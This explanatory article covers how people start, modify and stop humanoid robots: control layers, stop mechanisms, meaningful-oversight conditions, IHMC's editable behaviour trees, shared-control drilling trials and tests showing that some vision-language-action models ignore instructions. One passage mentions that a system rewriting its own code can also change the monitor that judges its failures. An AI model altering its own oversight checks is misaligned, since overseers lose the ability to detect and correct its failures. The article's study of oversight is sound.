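# Human-in-the-loop control of humanoid robots: how people start, change and stop what a robot does

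## How a command becomes a movement, and where an operator can step in

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body, with a torso, two arms, a head that carries cameras and, usually, two legs on which it must actively balance. *Humanoid Factors* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) reserves the full sense of the term for robots that walk on two legs and have hands dexterous enough to manipulate an object while holding it. It classes the others as partial forms, including upper bodies mounted on a fixed stand or on wheels. The difference matters for control because a robot on two legs may fall over when its motors lose power, while one on a stand or a wheeled base will usually stay upright.

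For most of the history of robotics, engineers programmed each motion in advance. Many current humanoids instead run on neural networks trained on recordings of human and robot movement. A person can ask such a robot in ordinary words to do a task that nobody programmed. Human-in-the-loop control, in the broad sense, covers the ways people direct, correct and stop these machines. Manufacturers shipped more than 38,000 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, over 16,000 of them in the third quarter, according to the market research firm Counterpoint, cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and public venues, where the people nearest the robot are often not in charge of it.

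An operator is anyone with the power to direct the robot, such as the owner in a kitchen, a worker on a factory line, a supervisor on site, or a remote pilot who watches through the robot's cameras. That power consists of the authority to start an action, to modify it before or during execution, and to stop it. An operator can hold one of these without the others. *Hector UI* (2025) describes a control interface for rescue and inspection robots whose operator can pause or stop an autonomous mission at any time, but must halt it to make any change the running program does not already support. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), a survey with a checklist for factory use, calls for more control than this, with operators able to pause, modify, query or halt a task instantly and never "locked out", even while the robot is recovering from an error.

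### Instruction, reception and execution

The path from a request to a movement can be divided into three stages. In the instruction stage, a person states what they want. In the reception stage, the robot's software turns the words into a goal or a plan. In the execution stage, the robot moves. These stages are only for convenience, and roboticists have used similar ones that divide the process at different points.

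The closest published work is *Communicating, Interpreting, and Executing High-Level Instructions for Human-Robot Interaction* (Trivedi, Langley and colleagues, 2011), in which a small wheeled robot took commands for a mock rescue in an office corridor, with coloured boxes in place of injured people. The operator phrased each command in restricted English, with marker words for order and conditions. A translator turned the command into a nested list and then into a hierarchy of skills. An execution program worked through the hierarchy in short cycles, checking each time which skill suited the surroundings. When the task was complete, the robot waited for the next command, so the operator gave commands between tasks. The robot also had emergency stop buttons, but these were on the robot itself, and in the scenario that motivated the work the operator stayed outside the building.

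Everything that passed between the stages of that system was readable: a named skill, a condition, an order. Learned models blur the boundaries between stages, and a single network may produce both the plan and the motion. Liu and Zhang (2017), reviewing robots that take instructions in natural language, divide the research into understanding the instruction, generating a plan, and "knowledge-world mapping", or tying the robot's knowledge to the physical things around it. The three-stage scheme groups all three under reception, but a robot can parse a sentence perfectly and still attach it to the wrong object.

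### The layers and their speeds

Engineers commonly build a humanoid's software in layers that run at different rates. The survey *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls them System 2, System 1 and System 0. System 2 is a planner, often a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that takes images and text together. System 1 is typically a vision-language-action model (VLA), a network that maps camera images and a verbal instruction to robot movements. System 0 includes the whole-body controller, the fast software that keeps the robot balanced and tracks the motions commanded by the layer above. Another survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), likewise describes humanoid control as a vision-language layer over a learned whole-body controller. Not every design has all three layers; *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) drops the middle one and lets the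 planner call ready-made skills.

The American company Figure gives the most concrete numbers. In its *Helix*, the planner is a vision-language model that updates 7 to 9 times a second (roughly every 110 to 140 milliseconds), and a faster network sets targets for the upper body 200 times a second (every 5 milliseconds). *Introducing Helix 02* describes a later version that extends the faster layer to the whole body and adds a learned controller beneath it, which runs 1,000 times a second (every millisecond) to handle balance and contact.

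Other planners run far more slowly. Qin and colleagues list one that issues a new goal twice a second and another, Hi Robot, that issues a new subtask about once a second or whenever the user interjects. In a third, Agentic GR00T 2, the supervising program consults the planner after the robot releases an object, after a check confirms completion, or after 45 seconds if neither has happened. An operator who can only reach the planner may therefore wait anywhere from a small fraction of a second to 45 seconds before it next runs.

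A person needs roughly a quarter of a second to respond to even a simple, expected signal. In that time, a 1,000 Hz controller issues about 250 commands. An operator can therefore supervise the plan and stretches of movement long enough to see, but not the individual commands that keep the robot balanced.

The length of those pieces depends on action chunks, which are short sequences of movements that a model commits to at once before it takes a new observation. *HAF-VLA* (2026) describes a humanoid model that predicts 100 steps at a time. It builds on an existing VLA named π0.5, for which Qin and colleagues list 50 actions a second. At that rate a full chunk would last two seconds, but this is an upper limit because robots often run only part of a chunk before they compute the next. A related technique, real-time chunking, freezes the actions that the robot will carry out while the model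 computes its next chunk. This makes motion smoother, but new information can no longer change the frozen actions.

### "Bring me the cup"

Suppose a person in a kitchen says "bring me the cup" to a humanoid with this kind of stack. Microphones pick up the voice and speech recognition turns it into text. *A Review of Natural-Language-Instructed Robot Execution Systems* describes this as the typical first step. The person has used the authority to start. At this point they can act on the words, by adding "the blue one" or saying "never mind". The robot hasn't moved yet, so a correction takes a second or two of speech.

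During reception, the software has to fill in what the command left out. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human–Robot Collaboration* (Lagomarsino, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who says "Be careful with that". The software must work out what "that" is and what careful handling means in the situation. For the cup, the open questions include which cup the person means, whether it is full, and whether to hand it over or set it down. The planner combines the text with the camera images and produces a plan such as "walk to the counter, grasp the blue cup, walk back, hold it out".

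Here the operator can act on the plan if it is in a form a person can read. Hi Robot's planner passes readable sentences to the motion layer. Helix's planner passes a latent vector, a list of numbers meaningful only to the receiving network, so an operator cannot pick out a step and remove it. Qin and colleagues note that text, paths and waypoints can be checked but carry less information than latent signals, which are opaque to monitoring.

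Some systems hand the decision back to the operator without being asked. KnowNo, a planner in the same survey, uses the likelihoods of its options to narrow them to a plausible set and requests help if the choice is ambiguous. SafeGate, a safety filter, defers to the user when it meets a hazard that no verified template covers. In both, the person decides whether to start when the software would otherwise have acted on a guess.

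However, editing the plan does not always change the robot's motion. In the EBench experiments that Qin and colleagues report, a planning model could choose how many steps to delegate to a VLA, but the VLA received the original task instruction every time. If the cup robot worked this way, an operator could change the plan from the blue cup to the red one, but the layer that moves the arm would still receive "bring me the cup".

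Once the robot is walking, the simplest way to intervene is another spoken command. In Helix, the command goes to the planner, which continuously rewrites the latent vector in shared memory. The motion layer always uses the latest version, so a new request can change a movement without halting it first. Stopping the robot takes more care. Where commands wait in a queue, a program can cancel those that have not begun, but the one already running has to be stopped separately. *HODAgent* (2026) describes a humanoid that was asked to find a person in black and wave to him. Its planner sent the robot forward in half-metre moves, and the robot had completed three when a stop request came in, with the approach task still active. In a system like this, a stop has to end the task as well as the current step, or the planner will send another half-metre move.

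The operator may also take control of the robot's body in the middle of a task, which is called a takeover. For instance, if the robot's fingers close on the cup's rim, a remote pilot can guide the hand lower. The pilot controls the motion directly, bypassing both the command and the plan, though a walking robot's whole-body controller normally keeps it balanced.

Motor power is the last thing a person can act on. In an emergency stop, a person triggers the stop through a safety-rated channel that does not depend on the robot's AI. In a protective stop, the robot's own safety system triggers it, for example when someone comes too near. Cutting power is close to ideal for stopping an arm bolted to a bench, but a humanoid carrying hot coffee across a kitchen needs motor power to stay upright. This is why safety standards distinguish stops by when the power goes off.

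| When | What the person acts on | Start | Modify | Stop | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and during speech | Words | Make the request | Rephrase it, add "the blue one" | Withdraw it | Seconds of speech |
| Before the robot moves | Plan | Approve the plan or a step | Edit a step, answer a question | Reject the plan | About 0.1 s to 45 s between planner updates, plus the person's reading time |
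| While the robot walks or grasps | Motion | Release the next step | Give a new command, or take over | Cancel the task, including the step in progress | 5 to 33 ms per motion target; up to seconds per chunk |
| At any moment | Motor power | Switch on, or reset after a stop | No means of modifying | Emergency stop | Independent of the AI's layers |

Most actions end without intervention. Figure added an estimate of the percentage of the task completed to Helix's outputs, so the model predicts when it will finish. An operator's stop command overrides that estimate, and if the estimate is wrong, the operator has to notice that the robot has finished too early or is still going. After pressing stop, a person about to reach for the cup needs confirmation that the robot has stopped moving. Qin and colleagues warn that a stop request does not guarantee this, and that a planner also needs confirmation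 of the robot's actual state before it plans again.

### In the loop, on the loop, and at the controls

A human is in the loop when the robot needs a person's input or approval to continue. If the robot continues by itself while a person watches and may intervene, the human is on the loop, which engineers also call supervisory control. In teleoperation, a person controls the robot's body directly, often from a distance. One errand can involve all three. For example, an owner might approve the robot's plan, watch it walk, and call in a remote pilot when it needs to grasp something.

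The two kinds of loop differ in what happens when the person doesn't respond. A robot with a person in the loop doesn't move without an answer, while a robot with a person on the loop carries on, whether the person is content, distracted or out of the room. *From Proposal to Execution* (2026) builds this difference into a mathematical model of shared control. In teleoperation the human executes the action. In supervised autonomy the robot executes it, and the human's attention affects how reliably it does so. In the advisory form the robot proposes an action *a* in a situation *s*, and the human accepts with a probability *ρ*(*s*, *a*); if the human declines, they act in their own way instead. Authorization follows the same acceptance rule. The model treats failed interaction, such as low attention, separately, with a fallback that starts because contact has broken down and nobody has weighed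 the proposal. Designers of a cup-fetching robot also have to choose that fallback. Standing still is reasonable in a kitchen, but a robot that stands still in a doorway during a fire could block the way out.

Approving a robot's actions takes time. An experiment named Embo-Harness, also described in Qin and colleagues' survey, gives some idea of how much, though the reviewer was an AI model rather than a person. On 20 tasks, with three trials each, a model that reviewed the actions a VLA proposed reached 96.7% success and took 14.8 minutes per task. When the same model chose at each step whether to act itself or to delegate, success fell to 58.3% and the time to 4.4 minutes. A human reviewer would work at a different speed and miss different errors, and the figures don't measure safety. But they do suggest why a manufacturer would want to move people from in the loop to on the loop, and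 that the robot might then succeed less often.

### Other ways to divide the process

Supervisory control predates robots with learned behavior. The engineer Thomas Sheridan developed it at MIT from the 1960s on, for remote manipulators whose operators could not steer every movement because signals took too long to arrive. In his account, the human supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer what to do, monitors the result, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the experience. The three stages used here, instruction, reception and execution, give less attention to the person. Two of them describe the machine, and the person seems to have no role after giving the instruction. Sheridan's scheme covers the person's role throughout the job and is the better guide to an operator's workload. This section keeps the three stages because they show more clearly where inside the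 machine an intervention takes effect.

In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided automation differently, by the kind of mental work it replaces: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing the action. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) explains that these correspond to human sensing, perception, decision-making and response, and that each can have its own level of automation. For decisions, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019) reproduces an adapted version, at the low end of which the human does everything until the computer carries out the decision. In the original, the computer at level five acts if the person approves, at level six it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level ten it acts and ignores the person.

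Levels five and six correspond roughly to in the loop and on the loop, but the scale also makes clear that a person has limited time to veto an action. Reception contains the first three of the four functions, which can be automated separately. For example, a robot might find every cup in the room by itself and let its owner choose one. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* reports that automated acquisition and analysis can help people even when reliability is as low as 70%, whereas the value of automated decisions and actions depends more on people trusting them to the right degree. This supports putting the human checkpoint between analysis and decision, before the robot commits to a cup.

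Dekker and Woods, cited in *Discovering the Sweet Spot*, criticise this model. They object that lists of levels assume technology can replace humans and make such systems look easy to design, as if one could pick a number and hand over that much of the work. In a real kitchen, the division of labour may shift several times a minute, so it matters who controls it. *Cyber Human Interaction* (2022) distinguishes adaptive systems, in which the machine sets the level of automation, from adaptable ones, in which the user does. An operator who can always stop an adaptive robot still cannot decide when it needs approval.

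Lagomarsino and colleagues, in the 2026 *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*, treat the exchange between person and robot as a two-way communication channel. Human signals pass through a translating layer into planning and role allocation, where the system determines who leads and who assists, and then through a control layer to the robot. Feedback such as motion cues, vibration, speech or a display returns to the person and shapes the next signal, a step that the three stages leave out. The review excludes low-level control, so it gives little detail on the area where a humanoid differs most from a robot arm.

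That omission is the most serious fault of the three-stage scheme. *From Human-Computer Interaction to Human-Robot Social Interaction* (2014) applies the psychologist Donald Norman's seven-stage theory of action to robots. In the last three stages, after the machine has acted, the person perceives the state of the system, interprets it and evaluates it against the original intention. If the robot returns with the wrong cup, its owner must notice the mistake and work out whether the speech recognition, the plan or the grasp was at fault before they can tell whether to repeat the request, reword it or fetch the cup themselves. If the robot doesn't explain its plan, the owner has to guess what went wrong.

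The scheme also ends with the movement, but the robot's learning continues afterwards. A correction made today may become training data or a revised skill, so the same four words may set off a different movement next week. Qin and colleagues note that when a system rewrites its own code between tasks, an edit that fixes a recurring failure can also change the monitor used to judge failures. Being able to modify a task therefore gives an operator less control than it seems, unless someone also controls what the robot keeps from it.

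### When oversight means something

A person can occupy any of these positions without having meaningful control over the robot. In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two requirements for meaningful human control, mainly with autonomous weapons in mind. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings. The second, tracing, requires that the outcome can be traced back to at least one person in the chain of design and use who understands what the system can do and their own moral responsibility for its effects. Neither requires a person to operate the system directly. Someone who presses "approve" without understanding the system does not satisfy the tracing requirement.

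Those requirements need a more practical form for an operator facing a moving machine. Human oversight of a humanoid is meaningful when four conditions hold: the operator knows what is happening, the operator has time to decide, the robot obeys, and intervening leaves people safe. The first condition comes from tracing. The third is a narrower version of tracking, because a system that tracks human reasons might sometimes do well to delay a literal command, such as an order to drop a pan of boiling water at once. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a general framework for human oversight, describes a similar sequence of monitoring, deciding and intervening. Its example is a radiologist, who can overrule a false reading by editing a report. The fourth condition is needed because a humanoid has weight and height, so the intervention itself can hurt someone.

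Each of these conditions can fail on its own. An owner in the next room may not know that the robot has picked up a cup of hot coffee. An owner who sees the cup tilt may know what is wrong but have only half a second to act. If the owner shouts "stop" in time, the robot's planner may not process the command until the current step ends. If the owner hits the emergency stop, the robot may obey instantly but then fall towards the child beside it. The lowest-level controls act fastest and are the most reliably obeyed, but on a two-legged robot they are also the most likely to be unsafe. A spoken request lets the robot stop on its feet, but only if every layer between the words and the motors passes it on.

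## A door-opening humanoid whose operator approves and edits each step

At the 2013 Trials of the Robotics Challenge run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, operators commanded robots task by task to open doors, turn valves and do similar jobs. *Language Defined Behavior for Humanoid Control*, by McGill, Yi and colleagues, describes how a team from the University of Pennsylvania and UCLA handled the valve. Their software stored the valve's position and angle and used them to generate a series of actions: approach the valve, grasp it, rotate it, and return the arms to their starting position. If the robot's first view of the valve was good enough, it could run the whole series by itself. Otherwise the operator commanded each action and refined it as needed. This took training, and the robot often stood idle waiting for the next command or confirmation.

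The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) came second in the 2015 Finals. In his doctoral dissertation, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*, Calvert (2026) recounts that teams had an hour for eight tasks that a person could finish in under five minutes. ("Loco-manipulation" means walking and handling objects in one task.) IHMC's operator dragged a virtual door or valve onto the robot's 3D scan until it lined up with the real one, then stepped through a script of actions. A fall while climbing out of the car would have lost the competition, so the team previewed the robot's next movements before allowing them.

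### The action list, the preview and the progress bar

IHMC later used this approach on Nadia, a humanoid it developed with Boardwalk Robotics. *Authoring and Operating Humanoid Behaviors On the Fly using Coactive Design Principles* (Calvert, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) describes an interface for "authoring", in which an operator builds a behaviour from explicit actions while the robot is powered on. An action might be a place to stand, a position for a hand, or a command to close the fingers. The operator sets most actions relative to an object, so a hand position a few centimetres from a door handle still applies when the robot starts from a different spot.

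The screen lists the actions. A button labelled "Manually" runs only the selected action, and the robot then waits, so the operator is in the loop between actions. A checkbox lets the robot proceed through the list automatically, which puts the operator on the loop.

By 2024 the list had become a tree, described in *A Behavior Architecture for Fast Humanoid Robot Door Traversals* (Calvert, Penco and colleagues, 2024). A standard behaviour tree is a branching plan that a program re-checks from the top many times a second. Leaves, the nodes at the ends of the branches, move the robot or gather data. The nodes above them control what runs. A sequence node runs its branches in order as long as they succeed, and a fallback node runs another branch when one fails. IHMC's version is closer to an ordinary program, because it reads from top to bottom as one long sequence. A pointer marks the next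 action, and the operator can move it.

For a pull door with a lever handle, the tree has the robot walk up, turn its chest, bring its left hand to the handle, grasp it, turn it, pull the door, block the panel with its right hand and walk through. For each action, the tree also specifies an earlier one that must finish first. Actions that don't depend on each other can overlap, so the robot can raise an arm while it is still walking.

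The preview shows a transparent copy of the robot performing the upcoming actions on screen, with white lines tracing the paths. The operator can play the motion or scrub back and forth, as in a video, to see whether an elbow would hit the door frame. The 2023 version showed only a transparent arm and hand. Its designers noted that it lacked a preview of the whole robot, and warned that the robot might bump into a table on arrival and fall.

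While an action is running, a progress bar shows the estimated time remaining. A plot shows how far the hand or foot is from its target as a single distance, so the operator has only one number to watch. Green marks good tracking and red marks error, and a log shows messages from the robot. The preview has already shown the operator what should happen, so this display is for noticing problems.

In the current system, an operator can move a footstep, change a grip or insert a new action, and try it on the live robot without restarting anything. The robot and the operator's screen exchange copies of the tree 30 times a second, according to a 2026 paper by Calvert, Penco and colleagues that has the same title as the dissertation, *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots*. The robot can change some of the same entries as the operator, such as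 a footstep's position, which it updates as it gets a better view of the door. If two changes conflict, the system keeps the newer one, whether it came from the operator or the robot.

The operator can pause the robot, run single steps or start automatic execution, but the robot's own computer keeps track of the task. If the screen crashes or the connection drops, the robot can carry on or stop in a controlled way, depending on how the behaviour's author programmed it. This is sensible for a robot halfway through a spring-loaded door, because stopping there could be worse than finishing the task. However, an operator who loses the connection can no longer pause the robot from the screen and has to rely on what the behaviour's author decided in advance.

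### How long it takes

| Robot and year | Behaviour | Authoring time | Execution time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia, 2023 | Pick up and set down a can of soup | 38 min | 1 min 46 s, step by step |
| Nadia, 2023 | Push door | 33 min | 35 s, automatic |
| Nadia, 2024 | Push doors | Not reported | Under 20 s, automatic |
| Nadia, 2024 | Pull doors | Not reported | About 10 s longer than push doors, automatic |
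| Alex, 2026 | First pull door | 11 h 10 min | 30 to 45 s, automatic |
| Alex, 2026 | First push door | 2 h | 21 to 34 s, automatic |

The two Nadia runs from 2023 can't be used to measure how much time approval adds, because the robot did one task step by step and the other automatically. Much of the work came before execution. Calvert and colleagues report that the soup run was around 14 times faster than its authoring, though their timings give a factor of about 21. Moving the hand from its first approach to the point where it could grasp the can took 39 seconds, more than a third of the run.

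Between the 2023 and 2024 papers, the time for a push door fell from 35 seconds to under 20. Calvert and colleagues credit overlapping actions with doubling the speed, but the robot also had faster arms than earlier machines and a better vision system, which found door handles with a neural network instead of printed markers. They did not test each change separately. The 2024 paper reports more than twenty working behaviours in a year but no authoring times, so it does not show whether authoring got faster.

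The group has since moved to other robots, mainly Alex, a fully electric humanoid with five-fingered hands that sees through two colour cameras in its head. Authoring the first pull-door behaviour on Alex took five sessions over five days, partly because the team was still getting to know the new hardware. Adapting that behaviour to a real break-room door took another 1 hour 54 minutes. These times are much longer than the 33 minutes on Nadia, but they cover more of the task. Calvert and colleagues explain in the 2026 paper that the 33 minutes covered only opening the door from a standing position, with the help of a printed marker, and that a person teleoperated the walk through the doorway. By the end of the sessions on Alex, the robot did everything by itself, without markers.

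All of these times come from expert operators at IHMC, which built the system. New operators would presumably take longer, but IHMC has not measured how much longer.

Operators can now also specify what the robot should do when an action fails. In one run, a person pulled the door out of Alex's hand four times. After each pull, the robot checked its 3D image, found too few points where the door panel should be, and went back to the handle. It then waited for someone standing in the doorway to move. An operator had set up these checks on the live system, whereas the similar reactions in Nadia's 2024 demonstrations were hard-coded.

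### Why the operator's authority is strong here

The operator can read the plan before the robot runs any of it. Each line names an action, and selecting it shows the target, the duration and the object it refers to. Unlike a change of plan in the EBench experiments described earlier, an edit on Nadia or Alex reaches the motors, because the edited line is the command sent to the whole-body controller. Learned models that produce movement directly from images and words often have no such line to edit.

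Step-by-step mode also gives the operator time to think. The robot stands and balances while the operator studies the preview, so a minute of thought only delays the work by a minute. Once the action starts, the operator no longer has this time. On Alex, unlatching a pull door takes about 4 seconds and pulling it clear takes another 15, and the operator approves each of these movements as a whole. In automatic mode, the robot carries out the same readable plan in half a minute, moving several parts of its body at once.

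Operators can miss faults even when the plan is easy to read. An arm action can specify either a set of joint angles or a point in space. While tuning an arm position, operators often switched to a point in space and forgot to switch back. When the action ran later, the arm would "go crazy", as Calvert puts it, trying to reach wherever that point had been during authoring. His team added a small symbol to the list so that operators could tell the two kinds of action apart at a glance. Another fault, fixed in April 2026, made the robot act on outdated object positions in automatic mode, so the arm could reach for where an object used to be even though the plan on the screen was correct.

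The preview has a similar limit because it calculates positions and not forces, so it can show that a hand will reach the handle but not that the robot will stay on its feet. Since March 2026, operators have been able to run an entire behaviour on a simulated robot, with the door placed at a saved position instead of detected. They previewed the break-room door behaviour this way before trying it. The real door's lever had a stronger spring than the lab door's, and Alex kept falling on the way through until the operator rewrote the footsteps.

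Of the four conditions for meaningful oversight, IHMC's system therefore best meets the knowledge condition and, in step-by-step mode, the time condition. It does least for safety, because the robot can still fall during an approved step, and approval doesn't make the fall less dangerous.

### What it costs

Besides taking time to author, this kind of control limits the robot to what someone has built from the available parts. The 2026 system has 16 types of node, including walking, moving an arm, turning something about an axis, waiting and checking a condition. It is not yet good at working out which way an object is facing, so its sorting demonstrations use balls, which a hand can grasp from any direction. Calvert and colleagues acknowledge that the robot cannot write behaviours for itself, which limits it to situations that a person has thought through in advance. For example, it could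 not respond to "bring me the cup" unless an operator had already authored a behaviour for fetching the cup.

Longer tasks are less reliable because each added behaviour can fail. In July 2024, Nadia searched a mock building using seven main behaviours, such as opening doors and moving a couch. If each behaviour succeeds nine times out of ten, and the failures are independent, the whole demonstration succeeds with probability 0.9⁷, or about 48%. An operator who approves each step can catch a failure and retry, but has to be present for all seven behaviours.

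The obvious alternative is to train a neural network. From March to October 2025, IHMC tried to use vision-language-action models (VLAs) for parts of tasks such as opening the door, but gave up after failing to reproduce published results. Calvert concludes that the models were not yet an off-the-shelf solution, though he says his team may simply have had a bug. Others have had more success with DoorMan, a learned system for humanoids that opens doors in 15.4 seconds on average with an 83% success rate. Calvert and colleagues argue that their own approach is quicker to change, because adapting DoorMan would usually mean adjusting a simulation and retraining overnight. They measured their own two hours but only estimated DoorMan's timeline, so the comparison favours their system more than the evidence justifies. It is better established that their operator can change one step without changing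 the rest.

The two approaches can be combined, because IHMC's tree can hold a learned skill as a single node, which an operator could approve or skip like any other. The operator would control when the skill runs but have much less control over how it runs.

### Sharing a single movement

IHMC's operator approves an action and then lets the robot carry it out, whereas in shared control the person and the robot steer the same movement at the same time. *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, tested shared control on drilling holes, placing brackets and fastening screws in a laboratory mock-up of a building façade. The robot has two industrial arms but no legs, so it doesn't need to balance. On a humanoid, the whole-body controller might have to alter a shared arm movement to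 keep the robot upright, which these experiments could not test.

The study divides authority into three layers. A person leads the top layer, choosing goals and judging risks. In the shared middle layer, the person gives rough guidance and the robot refines it, for example by lining up a drill. The robot leads the bottom layer, which controls force and tracks the planned path many times a second.

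A common formula for shared control is

*u* = *a* · *u*_human + (1 − *a*) · *u*_robot

where *u* is the command that goes to the robot, *u*_human and *u*_robot are the commands from each side, and *a* is the person's share of control, between 0 and 1. Suppose an operator moves a drill to the right at 4 cm/s, while the robot's camera indicates that the target is to the left and its software asks for 1 cm/s in that direction. With *a* = 0.7, the drill moves right at 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 1 = 2.5 cm/s. With *a* = 0.2, the result is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 1 = 0, and the drill stands still although neither side asked it to stop. Blending works well when both sides want roughly the same thing. When they disagree, it can produce a movement that nobody chose, and the operator may not be able to tell why.

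Chen and colleagues do use this formula, with preset values of *a*. They describe autonomy as a continuous spectrum, but *a* stays fixed within each stage of a task and changes only at set events, such as when the drill is aligned or makes firm contact. If the operator disagrees with the robot, they can squeeze a grip button on the virtual-reality controller to replace the blend entirely with their own command.

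Limits on force, speed and working area apply to the operator's commands as well, and the emergency stop overrides everything else. The emergency stop is the only override that the study lists for the drilling and screw-fastening stages, so the operator can stop these movements but not adjust them. It took about 120 milliseconds to act. An arm moving at the contact speed limit of 8 cm/s would travel about one centimetre in that time.

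### What the construction trials found

Ten people with no experience of virtual-reality teleoperation did each task 100 times in total with full manual control and 100 times with shared control. The researchers also ran each task 100 times with a preprogrammed routine, without human help.

| Task | Full teleoperation | Shared control | Preprogrammed routine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a hole | 53% success | 82% | 96% |
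| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Fastening a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |

The routine also drilled faster, taking 15 seconds compared with 39 for shared control and 93 for teleoperation. The conditions suited it, since the targets were known and the cameras were calibrated. The measure of success was also generous, because a hole counted even if it was slightly out of place. With shared control, the successful holes were off by 23 millimetres on average.

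When drilling became harder, shared control often overtook the automatic routine. With three-quarters of the target hidden, the routine succeeded 33% of the time and shared control 73%. With other objects moving around the workspace, the rates were 42% and 74%. The routine stayed ahead under mild disturbances, such as hiding a quarter of the target. People helped most when the robot's perception was unreliable, because they could look again, correct the target and retry. The routine could not retry, so part of shared control's advantage may come from the second attempt and not from human judgement. A fairer comparison would be with an automatic system that could also retry, as Alex does with a door.

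Operators found shared control less tiring than teleoperation. For the drilling task, their average score on a standard workload questionnaire was 32.9 with shared control and 61.7 with teleoperation, where lower is easier.

A separate drilling experiment varied which steps the person controlled. When people chose the target and made the rough approach, and the robot did the rest, 88% of attempts succeeded. When people also did the fine alignment, success fell to 72%, and the average error in the drill's angle rose from 3 degrees to 12. People in the main experiment also controlled three of the five steps, but they withdrew the drill instead of aligning it, and 82% of attempts succeeded. They had more freedom to recover from mistakes, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the number of steps a person controls is a poor measure of how much that control helps, since these novices helped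 more by choosing where to drill than by keeping the drill straight.

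## Whether robots act on the words they are given

On IHMC's robots, the operator edits an explicit action and the whole-body controller carries out the edited version. A robot run by a VLA receives a sentence instead, and the network that turns the sentence into movement may have learned to largely ignore it. This is hard to notice from outside. If a robot has only ever learned to fetch the cup in a particular kitchen, it might bring the cup there whatever it is told, and a person who says "bring me the cup" will assume that it followed the request.

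Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoboFollow* that many standard tests of robot models have a flaw they call "low scene entropy". When a scene allows only one task, a model can work out what to do from the camera image and score highly while barely using the instruction.

### When the scene gives the task away

The effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a scene allows *k* tasks, a person is equally likely to ask for any of them, and no single movement completes two. A robot that ignores language picks task *i* with some probability *q*ᵢ, whatever the person said. The person wanted that task with probability 1/*k*, so even if the robot never drops anything, its chance of success is

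(1/*k*)·*q*₁ + (1/*k*)·*q*₂ + … + (1/*k*)·*q*ₖ = 1/*k*

because the *q*s add up to 1. With 16 tasks the limit is 6.25%, with two it is 50%, and with one it is 100%. A perfect score in a one-task scene therefore says nothing about whether the robot uses language.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested three VLAs on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, first with the instruction and then without it.

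| Model | With instructions, average | No instruction: Spatial | Object | Long | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 83.2% | 98.2% | 85.0% | 10.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 68.2% | 56.6% | 71.6% | 10.2% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 28.0% | 26.8% | 15.6% | 3.4% |

In the Spatial, Object and Long groups, the scene almost always determines the task. In the Goal group, ten tasks share one scene, so a robot given no instruction should succeed at most 10% of the time. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded exactly 10% of the time, and π0.5 came so close that chance can explain the difference. π0 did badly without instructions even where the scene determined the task. It may rely more on language, or the blank instruction may have disrupted it because it was unlike anything in its training.

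Information theory expresses the same point as conditional mutual information. This measures how much the instruction reduces uncertainty about the robot's action for someone who can already see the scene:

*I*(*A*; *L* | *V*) = *H*(*A* | *V*) − *H*(*A* | *V*, *L*)

Here *A* is the action, *L* the instruction, *V* the view of the scene, and *H* the uncertainty in bits. If the robot ignores the words, the two terms on the right are equal and the mutual information is zero. The mutual information also cannot exceed *H*(*L* | *V*), the uncertainty about the instruction given the scene, which is zero when the scene allows only one instruction. *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (2025) uses this bound to explain how training produces robots that ignore the words. If the scenes in the training data nearly determine the instructions, a network that uses only the image makes only slightly larger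 errors than one that also uses the words, and training tends to settle on it because it is simpler. A robot that always does the right one of 16 equally likely tasks must get log₂ 16 = 4 bits from the instruction.

### Sixteen tasks in one scene

RoboFollow makes the words necessary. It simulates a two-armed robot at a table with simple coloured objects, and its 75 training tasks share only six starting arrangements. Four arrangements have 16 tasks each, one has seven and one has four, so the average uncertainty about the task is

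(64/75)·log₂ 16 + (7/75)·log₂ 7 + (4/75)·log₂ 4 = 3.78 bits

or roughly that of a choice among 14 equally likely tasks. By the same measure LIBERO averages 0.88 bits, less than a choice between two. The tasks cover spatial relations, object properties, routes and simple logic, such as "if A then do B else do C".

Guo and colleagues tested each model at four levels. For example, one instruction is to pick up the block to the right of the red ball. At the first level, the layout and wording are the same as in training. At the second, the red and green balls swap places, so the same words refer to a different block. At the third, the balls are back in their original places, but the original block is described as "the block to the left of the red cylinder". The fourth level changes both layout and wording. At all four levels, the robot needs only movements that appeared in its training.

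An intent score records whether the robot goes for the right object, direction or branch, even if it then fails to grasp anything. A separate execution score covers the physical result. A fifth of the marks depend on the robot doing nothing unrelated after it finishes.

The researchers fine-tuned nine models on 3,750 demonstrations. Seven were VLAs, and the other two, Motus and FastWAM, were world action models, which also learn to predict how a scene will change. The table gives their intent scores for spatial relations and, in the last column, their average over all four kinds of task.

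| Model | As trained | Objects moved | New wording | Both changed | Average, all tasks and levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% | 55.7% |
| ACoT-VLA | 100.0% | 8.7% | 60.9% | 48.0% | 53.5% |
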